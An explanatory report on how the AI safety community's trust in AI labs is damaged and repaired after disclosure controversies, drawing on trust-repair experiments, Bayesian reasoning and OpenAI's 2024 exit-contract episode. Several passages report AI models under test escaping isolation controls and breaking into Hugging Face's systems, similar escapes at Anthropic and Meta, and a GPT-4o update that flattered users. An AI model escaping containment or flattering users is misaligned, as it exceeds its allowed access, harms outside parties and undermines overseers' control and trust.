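# How the AI safety community's trust in AI labs falls and recovers after disclosure controversies

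## Why people who work on AI safety depend on what labs disclose

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their staff know how a model behaved in testing, what went wrong and which internal rules applied, but outsiders can find out little of this for themselves. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, evaluators, lab staff, funders, campaigners and forum writers whose main concern is preventing severe harm from AI. Much of their work requires some trust in the labs, meaning a willingness to rely on a lab's word or conduct without being able to check it.

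A disclosure controversy is a public dispute over a lab's failure to tell outsiders something they had reason to expect to hear. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each faced at least one.

### The safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI safety "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. The paper traces the community's ideas to effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of existential risk. Forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together, and its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. A lab's critics and its employees may therefore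 have read the same books and posted on the same websites.

Much AI safety research has happened outside academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says this spared researchers some of academia's baggage but perhaps also lost them some of its strengths. They often rely on reputation where other fields would check claims formally. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the finding by Ahmed and colleagues that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is more critical, calling the community insular and objecting that labs write their safety policies internally, without democratic deliberation.

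Members of the AI safety community share a background but disagree about the labs. Some work for the labs, and others work for independent evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR is funded by donations, though the labs give it access to their models and free usage. Lab employees and their critics argue publicly on the forums LessWrong and the EA (effective altruism) Forum. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions a speech by Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI's US branch, at a protest called Stop the AI Race. A fuller test report may give an evaluator what it wanted but offer much less to a campaigner who thinks the lab should not be building the model at all.

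### What only the labs can see

The largest gap in disclosure concerns models that labs have built but not released. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The public learned from people who spoke to the reporter that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

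Anthropic had already disclosed one such model, "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding and data generation, and the company had no plan to release it. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or see what precautions the company takes with it. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that two outside researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, think labs have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally.

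Even when a lab publishes its conclusions, the test results can be just as hard to inspect. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the section relied substantially on evidence that was not public: in-house research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the models. The contents page of Anthropic's report also has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Redactions are usually made at the lab's request.

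When a lab admits an outside evaluator, some of this knowledge reaches people beyond its own staff, but not necessarily the public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, or even which developer they are working with, and they discuss it by codename.

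In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that the claims labs do make about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Anyone who accepts a lab's judgement that "the risk is low" is trusting the lab both to weigh the evidence well and to report it honestly. Cotra wants labs and evaluators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own view, though those scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie.

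Outsiders also have to decide whether to take jobs at labs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) gives the recommendation "it's complicated", because some safety jobs there may be among the most useful available, while many other roles mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems. The careers organisation advises applicants to look for costly evidence of a company's intentions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, and to give less weight to what employees tell them, since people who work at a company tend to believe in its decisions.

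Funders face a similar choice when they decide on grants, as do career advisers when they decide what to recommend and evaluators when they decide whether to work on a lab's terms. People who work on policy have to decide whether voluntary promises are enough or whether to call for legislation. These options overlap, because labs' own safety policies served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

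### The documents in which labs disclose risk

A system card, which some labs call a model card, reports how a lab tested a model and what risks it found. Labs normally publish the card when they release the model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

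A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, that version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable policies within the following year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy appears to have influenced them.

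In a risk report, a lab argues how large the risks from its current models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires one every three to six months, even if the company has released nothing. Each report must cover all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading, but it promises to acknowledge each redaction. Axios noted that in the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

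An external evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). In particular, METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

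A model that a lab never releases may never get a system card. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for disclosure about these models too. It says labs should publish how they decide to scale up, disclose dangerous capabilities, and protect whistleblowers, who could reveal whether a lab was following its policy. It also accepts that transparency sometimes weakens security. Anthropic's risk reports partly meet this demand for disclosure, but the company decides which internal models are risky enough to include.

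### Four kinds of non-disclosure

A lab can fail to disclose a restriction on speech, a test result, a change to a model or a promise, or an incident. An outsider might find out about each of these in a different way, if at all.

Restrictions on speech are the hardest to detect because they silence the people who know about them. They usually take the form of a non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticise a company. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that also stopped them from acknowledging that the agreements existed. When such an agreement comes to light, anyone who had taken former employees' silence as a good sign has to reconsider it.

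If a lab releases a model without a system card, people notice that day, but if it publishes a card and leaves out an unwelcome test result, readers see no sign that anything is missing.

Outsiders can track changes to a lab's written promises if the lab keeps the old text available. Anthropic, for example, maintains a dated list of its policy versions, so critics can compare them. But if a company changes a chatbot's model without announcing it, users can only guess from the answers they get.

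When a model or its safeguards fail, the public may have to rely on the lab's account unless the incident affected someone outside the lab. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a separate AI company that could be asked for its own account. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and the public may have no source for such events but the lab. Even an outside victim does not guarantee a full account. When OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face incident, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) still listed things the company had not disclosed.

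### Early support for OpenAI and Anthropic

People in the safety community did not come to these disputes as neutral observers. Many had helped the labs or vouched for them.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on risk, and that a close relationship would help the funder respond to whatever happened. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

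Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, already advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the text before publication.

The grant had critics at the time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, called the arrangement "mutual validation", in which the funder got a board seat and OpenAI got the standing of an organisation that safety-minded people supported. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman was inferring motives, but the grant was an endorsement whatever the motives were, and Open Philanthropy itself listed greater legitimacy for safety work among the benefits it hoped for.

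Seven people who had left OpenAI, partly over differences about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Many in the community saw it as the more careful company, and safety-minded people took jobs there. In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours cited AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that ranked Anthropic first among the leading labs on avoiding extreme risks. 80,000 Hours also disclosed that Karnofsky, co-founder of its largest funder, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

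Because of this history, people judged the labs against more than their published words. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled a series of conversations in which Anthropic employees said that the company might have made vague promises about not pushing AI capabilities forward, but the scaling policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold it to. When the company rewrote the policy in 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be "a living document". Both descriptions can be accurate. A company may follow its own procedure for changing a policy and still disappoint someone who took a job, or recommended one to a friend, because of what the earlier version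 promised.

### Main episodes, 2024–2026

- May 2024: After a public outcry, OpenAI stops using financial pressure to obtain non-disparagement agreements from departing staff.
- December 2024 to January 2025: Epoch AI, which built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, faces criticism for disclosing OpenAI's funding late.
- March to April 2025: Google makes Gemini 2.5 Pro available and publishes a model card about three weeks later.
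- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering to users.
- May 2025: Anthropic amends a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider threat from its security standard.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy and gives up its unconditional commitment to pause.
- May 2026: METR finds that part of Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy does not adequately support its conclusion.
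- July 2026: OpenAI models break out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems; OpenAI publishes its findings on 26 August.
- Summer 2026: Anthropic and Meta report similar escapes during internal testing.
- October 2026: METR independently assesses how far AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

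## What research on trust repair predicts

Trust repair is what an offender does to regain trust, such as apologising, denying the charge, explaining, changing a policy or accepting outside checks. Psychologists and management researchers have tested which of these work. The offenders in their experiments were job applicants, partners in money games and ordinary companies, so applying the results to AI labs takes some extrapolation.

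### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, described trust much as above, as a willingness to be vulnerable to a party that one may be unable to monitor or control. In their model, trust depends on how readily a person trusts in general and on that person's beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so someone might think a lab is good at training models but bad at keeping them secure. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable.

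Integrity in this sense requires principles that the observer accepts, so consistency is not enough. A company that consistently pursues only profit, at any cost, lacks integrity unless the observer accepts that principle. A lab can therefore lose its critics' trust by breaking its safety policy or by following one they consider too weak.

Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more once they have dealt with the other party directly. They left it to others to test this. Open Philanthropy's early faith in the motives of OpenAI's leaders would fit that pattern, since it formed while Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to the company.

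The model also separates trust from cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if he knows a manager would punish the colleague for cheating. Similarly, an evaluator can work with a lab under a strict contract while trusting it very little, so outside checks may reduce the need for trust without restoring it.

Most experiments on trust repair compare competence violations, which people attribute to a lack of skill or care, with integrity violations, which people attribute to dishonesty or broken principles. A lab that publishes a test report late because its staff were overstretched has committed a competence violation. If it held the report back because the results were embarrassing, it has committed an integrity violation, but outsiders see the same late report in both cases.

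### Apology and denial

An apology admits guilt, which should lower trust, and expresses an intention to do better, which should raise it. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, argued that which effect is stronger depends on the offence. People take one excellent performance as good evidence of skill, since an incompetent person could not have managed it, and they excuse the occasional poor one. When judging honesty, they give little weight to one honest act, since dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, but they take a single dishonest act as a sign of someone's character. On this account, an apology should help after a competence violation and backfire after an integrity violation.

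To test this, Kim and colleagues showed 200 business students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior tax accounting job. The recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had filed a tax return understating a client's gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised, took responsibility and said it would not happen again, or she denied the charge and blamed office politics. The students rated her on seven-point scales.

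In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read a memo saying that a state accountancy board investigation had found her either guilty or innocent. The table shows her average integrity ratings in both experiments.

| Accusation | Later finding | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | None | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Dishonesty | None | 2.73 | 4.39 |
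| Lack of knowledge | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Dishonesty | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Lack of knowledge | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Dishonesty | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

While the charge was only a rumour, the prediction held for ratings of her integrity and for willingness to hire her and give her responsibility, but not for ratings of her competence or for general willingness to take a risk on her. Neither response fully restored trust. In a pilot study with 71 other students, an accusation of dishonesty cut the integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14 before she had replied.

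A lab in a disclosure controversy is usually more like the guilty applicant, because a leaked contract or a missing system card leaves little to deny. Once the board had confirmed that she was dishonest, denial no longer protected her integrity rating, and it hurt her chances of being hired (2.82, compared with 4.07 if she had apologised). On most other measures, though, the false denial did her almost no extra harm. Kim and colleagues worried that this gives guilty people a reason to lie and hope that nobody finds proof.

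Denial did the most damage when she had made an honest mistake. Students who learned that she had made the mistake and then denied it rated her integrity at 2.62, about as low as if she had cheated on purpose. This suggests that a lab that denies a testing error, and is later found to have made it, will be distrusted about as much as if it had deliberately concealed something.

The tax return was equally wrong in every version of the interview, and only the reason for the error changed. Labs therefore have an incentive to describe a concealment as an oversight, and critics have good reason to examine that description closely. A lab that gives no explanation is unlikely to do better. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which declining to confirm or deny was a poor response to both kinds of violation.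 Silence leaves the suspicion of guilt in place, as an apology does, and like a denial it gives no sign that anything will change.

Experiments with organisations as the offender have given mixed results. Fuoli et al. compared the two responses from a company and found that denial outperformed apology. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 participants, found that apologising after an ethical failure had mixed effects. The apology helped the organisation because participants found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, but it also had a drawback that the other two responses avoided. The content of an apology probably matters too. According to Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, earlier research found that people think an apology more sincere if it mentions changes in procedure. If a lab says how it will prevent a repeat, outsiders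 can also check later whether it did what it said.

### Recovery after deception

Measuring whether trust recovers over time takes more than one rating. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) followed 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, through seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return. The experimenters controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9, half the money, in the other five.

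Half the participants also received a handwritten note before each of the first two rounds that falsely offered to return $12. Everyone who passed the money lost the same amount, but only these participants had been lied to. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology for taking so much, both, or neither.

Among people who had not received the false notes, the promise raised the probability of passing the money in the third round by an estimated 58 percentage points. The gain was 51 points smaller among people who had received them, so the promise had almost no effect on that group. An apology without a promise had no significant effect on either group. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the apology in their experiment may have failed partly because, unlike the one in the job interview experiment, it did not include an assurance that the offence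 would not recur.

By the sixth round, the promise no longer mattered much even to people who had believed it, because they could now judge the partner by three fair rounds. The effect of the lies lasted longer. Among participants who received no promise or apology, those who had been deceived were still 36 points less likely to pass the money. After the last round, they rated the partner's trustworthiness 2.21 out of 7, while those who had only lost money rated it 3.48.

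Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". That is a strong claim to draw from a game with five fair rounds, and it depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the end of play. The apology was also weak, with no explanation, compensation or mention of the false notes. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of deception, because the partner's actions were the same for every participant and only the lies differed. If the result carries over to AI labs, a lab that openly drops a commitment should regain trust more easily than one that breaks the commitment while claiming to keep it.

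Participants in the game learned what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money, so a distrustful player still saw the partner's behaviour improve. This made trust easier to regain than it may be for a lab, because outsiders may never see a lab's behaviour improve. If a company quietly starts reporting every bad test result to its board, its critics have no new evidence, so the change can't restore their trust.

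### Why bad news weighs more than good

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which is now known as the asymmetry principle. In Slovic's research on nuclear power, bad news moved people's reported trust far more than good news did. One reason for the asymmetry is that a lie or an accident is a definite event that people remember, whereas good management is hard to see when nothing goes wrong. Slovic attributed conflicts over risk to the workings of participatory democracy rather than to public ignorance, and argued that technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust amplify these conflicts.

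Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. However, two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's reactions to news depended on how much they already trusted the nuclear industry or the food supply, as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Supporters and opponents of a lab can therefore read the same incident report and still differ widely in how much they trust the lab.

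In Slovic's study, one imagined piece of good news did substantially raise people's trust in a nuclear plant: an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists had legal authority to shut it down. The plant's managers would have given outsiders real power over them, which a reassuring statement or a good safety record does not do.

### Volunteering for checks and penalties

Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, asked whether it matters who proposes such an arrangement. In their first experiment, 198 students in Japan read a real newspaper report about a musical instrument maker that had recalled electric pianos because of a risk of shocks. They then read that the company would let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory on demand and publish the findings, and that it had promised to close the factory if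 the inspectors caught it deceiving them. Half read that the company had offered this itself, and half that it had agreed after demands from the government and consumer groups.

The students rated the company's motives 3.81 out of 5 when it had volunteered and 2.77 when it had not. These ratings covered honesty and care for consumers, so they correspond roughly to integrity and benevolence. The students also rated the company's ability higher when it had volunteered (3.54 against 2.94).

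Economists call this kind of arrangement hostage posting, because one party puts up something valuable that it will lose if it cheats. The arrangement can increase trust just by making cheating unprofitable. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) uses a simple game-theoretic model to show how a volunteered hostage can bind its owner and so give the other side a reason to trust. Volunteering a hostage can also be a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive or risky for someone without the quality it signals. For example, a company that planned to deceive inspectors would hesitate to stake its factory on their findings.

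To isolate the offer's effect as a signal, Nakayachi and Watabe ended the story with the committee finding no problems and disbanding. The company had nothing left at stake when the students rated it, but those who had read about a voluntary offer still rated it more favorably than the others did.

Their second experiment, with 313 students, concerned a fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. This time the students rated the company before and after reading the story, and one group read nothing about inspections. Ratings of the chain's motives fell by 0.86 points without inspections and by 0.70 with imposed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust recovered almost completely with voluntary inspections, where ratings fell by only 0.02 points.

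Students who read about imposed inspections were still as willing to eat at the restaurant as those who read about voluntary ones, and more willing than those who read of no inspections. Voluntary inspections did not make them expect fewer future incidents either. People may use a company's products because someone has inspected it, without thinking any better of its motives. A campaigner who wants AI labs to be safe might reasonably accept that and press for legally required inspections, even though labs would earn less goodwill from them.

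In a third experiment, 44 students played for real money with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner left a wallet and phone as security, either by choice or because the experimenter said to, and students sent the partner similar amounts in both cases. The experimenter then claimed that taking the security had been a mistake and restarted the game without it. Students whose partner had volunteered the security now sent more than before, and the others sent less. The stakes were only about $5, but in this experiment the voluntary offer changed what people did as well as what they said.

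Volunteering a check mattered most to people who had liked the company beforehand. Within the AI safety community, a lab's former supporters might therefore care much more than people who never trusted it about whether it offered a check freely or under pressure. The two groups will also disagree about which happened, since labs often make the offer after critics have started complaining.

Even voluntary inspection leaves some doubt. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) distinguishes trustworthiness from compliance, which means doing what another party wants when that party can see it and punish failure. A lab might comply perfectly while outside evaluators are in its offices and behave differently once they leave.

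### How much an apology or open records should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the idea of a costly signal more exact. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change confidence in the belief.

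In a hypothetical example, an observer thinks there is a 0.70 probability that a lab is candid, which gives odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.33. The observer then learns that the lab concealed something, and judges this five times more likely if the lab is not candid than if it is, so the likelihood ratio is 1/5. Multiplying the odds by 1/5 lowers them to about 0.47, or a probability of about 0.32.

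The next table shows how the lab's response should change that 0.32. The observer assumes that 90% of candid labs and 80% of other labs would apologise in this position. The observer also assumes that 60% of candid labs would open their records to outsiders, compared with 15% of other labs.

| Response | Probability if candid | Probability if not candid | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the lab is candid |
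|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Does not apologise | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Opens its records | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.00 | 0.65 |
| Keeps its records closed | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

An apology hardly helps because nearly every lab would make one, but for the same reason a lab that didn't apologise would look bad. A lab that opens its records regains most of the lost trust because one with more to hide would usually refuse. An apology can be stronger evidence if it admits facts that expose the company to lawsuits or other risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised over exit contracts in May 2024, and how much credit he deserved depends on whether a less candid company would have said the same thing.

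If a law forced every lab to open its records, the act of opening them would have a likelihood ratio of 1. This may explain why imposed inspections did so little to restore trust in the piano maker and the restaurant chain. Outsiders' findings from the records would still be evidence, and could greatly strengthen or weaken the observer's belief.

The same arithmetic can produce Slovic's asymmetry even if people reason rationally. Suppose a concealment comes to light in 2% of months at a candid lab and 10% of months at other labs, the same ratio of one to five. A month without such a revelation then has a probability of 0.98 at a candid lab and 0.90 elsewhere, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. If each month is independent, the lab needs 19 such months to offset one revealed concealment.

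How far trust recovers also depends on where it started. If a critic began with a belief of 0.30 that the lab was candid and accepted every other number in the example, that belief would fall to 0.08 after the concealment and recover only to 0.26 when the lab opened its records. The supporter's belief would be back at 0.65. Both would have reasoned correctly, even though the critic would still think the lab was probably not candid.

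The result depends on the probabilities the observer chooses, and there is no record of hundreds of similar labs to calculate them from. The formula also gives the wrong answer if people count the same evidence twice. For example, an apology and a promise that come from the same public relations plan may together give an observer little more information than either would alone.

### From a single offender to a whole company

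Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argued that findings from experiments on pairs of people apply poorly to organisations. In a company, many people share the blame, and leaders may not know at first what went wrong. The failure is often public, outside groups get involved, and one statement is rarely enough. The paper focuses on employees, who often know a company's history and have careers and reputations tied to it. That makes it especially relevant to labs whose own staff belong to the safety community.

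Gillespie and Dietz think employees judge an organisation's trustworthiness from six sources: its leaders and managers, its culture, its strategy, its structures and procedures, the external rules that govern it, and its public reputation. Each can contribute to a failure and may need repair. A chief executive's apology gives staff evidence about the company's leaders, but not about whether the company still rewards people for releasing a model before testing is finished.

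Dietz and Gillespie advise companies to acknowledge the incident within one to three days, give all the known facts and announce a full investigation. They suggest that a company consider waiting for the investigation before it apologises, unless it already knows that it was responsible. They also warn against denial where guilt is likely. This warning departs from the finding that denial works best against an accusation of dishonesty, but a company has to consider more than people's immediate reaction, and an investigation may later prove the denial false.

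Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, in *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, studied a British utility company that had manipulated data and committed fraud. They assessed its use of open investigation, accurate explanation, apology, penance and systemic reform. Because the study covers only one company, which tried several remedies, it cannot isolate which one worked. The case is more realistic than the experiments but leaves much less certainty about cause. There are few similar studies. *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions* notes that research on trust repair has largely looked at individuals and paid limited attention to organisations.

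The experiments also differ from the AI disputes in their stakes and relationships. Most participants were students who stood to lose a few dollars or nothing. They judged a stranger, a game partner or a company they knew only as customers, whereas many people in the safety community had much closer ties to the labs. Schweitzer and colleagues cite earlier theory that a violation does more harm in an established relationship than in a new one. If so, a lab can damage trust among its old supporters more than the results of their game suggest.

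The safety community is also more expert and better organised than a class of students. Participants in the experiments read one short account and could not investigate further, whereas people who follow AI labs can compare documents and question lab staff in public. A vague apology should therefore restore less trust with this audience than it did in the experiments, and a specific promise should restore more if the lab keeps it. But forum members also read one another's opinions before forming their own, so a hundred angry comments about a lab may contain much less independent evidence than a hundred separate ratings.

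## Exit contracts that stopped former staff from criticising labs

In the week of 13 May 2024, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model and lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left with a cordial message. Jan Leike wrote only "I resigned" and did not explain why for several days. Other former employees said nothing in public. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's exit papers forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and gave this as a reason for the silence.

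### What the papers said

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's value. Equity usually vests in stages, and employees tend to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. But OpenAI told departing staff in a separation letter that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep the vested equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and a confidentiality clause that covered the agreement itself, so people who signed could not disclose that they had.

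The contract also made signatories liable for all damages OpenAI might incur if they broke it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the weeks after Piper's article, pointed out that this liability had no upper limit. It also interpreted a clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others as a ban on almost anything that might reduce the company's value. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been bound by one of the agreements, thought the company meant the clause only to stop people from stealing its business relationships. A former employee deciding whether to publish criticism would have had to guess which interpretation a court would accept.

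Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, refused to sign the exit contract. He said publicly that he had to give up what would probably have become a huge sum. He was free to talk about the contract because he had not agreed to its confidentiality clause.

After Piper's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. If that was true, the threat had worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Sources close to the company told Piper that the statement was a change from the policy they knew. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality."

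On Saturday 18 May, Sam Altman acknowledged on social media that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said that OpenAI was changing it. He apologised and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

### Why the second report did more damage

By Altman's account, the company had used a bad clause and he had failed to notice. Researchers on trust repair would call this a competence violation. On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published a second report by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which made that explanation harder to believe. The table shows who had signed the most important documents.

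| Document | Terms | Signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Staff must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement in exchange for equity already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity, April 2023 | Vested equity disappears if a former employee does not sign; OpenAI decides who may sell equity | Sam Altman, chief executive |

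When Vox asked how the clauses had got, without Altman's knowledge, into papers he had signed, Kwon apologised for the distress to former staff but did not directly answer the question. Altman could have missed a clause in a long set of incorporation papers, but OpenAI did not offer that explanation.

In a leaked message to employees, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. But the separation letter with his signature on it includes the condition in plain language.

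The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured people to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

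Another former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional opportunities to sell shares in a private company for cash. This tactic was compatible with Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, because the man would still have owned his shares but been unable to sell them. Piper thought this made the apology hollow.

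After the first report, OpenAI's terrible contract could still be put down to an inattentive chief executive, but the second raised doubts about whether his apology was honest. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know about the terms. OpenAI's board had made a similar accusation when it briefly fired him in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but it gave no details. Piper suggested that some of the issues behind the firing might now be coming to light.

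OpenAI answered the second report that evening with a more specific statement. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, release former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and write to tell them so. In a mutual agreement, the company has also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI sent messages to former staff on Thursday 23 May, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing "a majority" of them.

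Piper called the new statement a huge step forward from the first apology because it named the steps OpenAI would take. She still wanted OpenAI to promise that it would never bar people from selling equity because they had criticised it or refused to sign. OpenAI's spokesperson had said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

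### The arithmetic of silence

Before May 2024, an outsider might reasonably have taken some comfort from how rarely former OpenAI staff complained. How much comfort was justified depends on how likely they were to speak if something was wrong. Suppose that ten former employees know about a serious problem, and that each would independently speak about it in public with probability *p*. The probability that all ten stay silent is:

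(1 − *p*)¹⁰

If *p* is 0.3, this comes to about 3%. If a contract cuts *p* to 0.02, it comes to about 82%.

The last column of the table gives the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that an observer should assign to the lab having a serious problem after hearing nothing. The observer starts at 50% and assumes that nobody would speak if the lab had no serious problem.

| Chance that each person would speak | Chance that all ten stay silent | Belief in a problem after silence |
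|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 45% |

When former staff are free to talk, their silence is nearly conclusive. Under the contract it moves the observer only from 50% to 45%.

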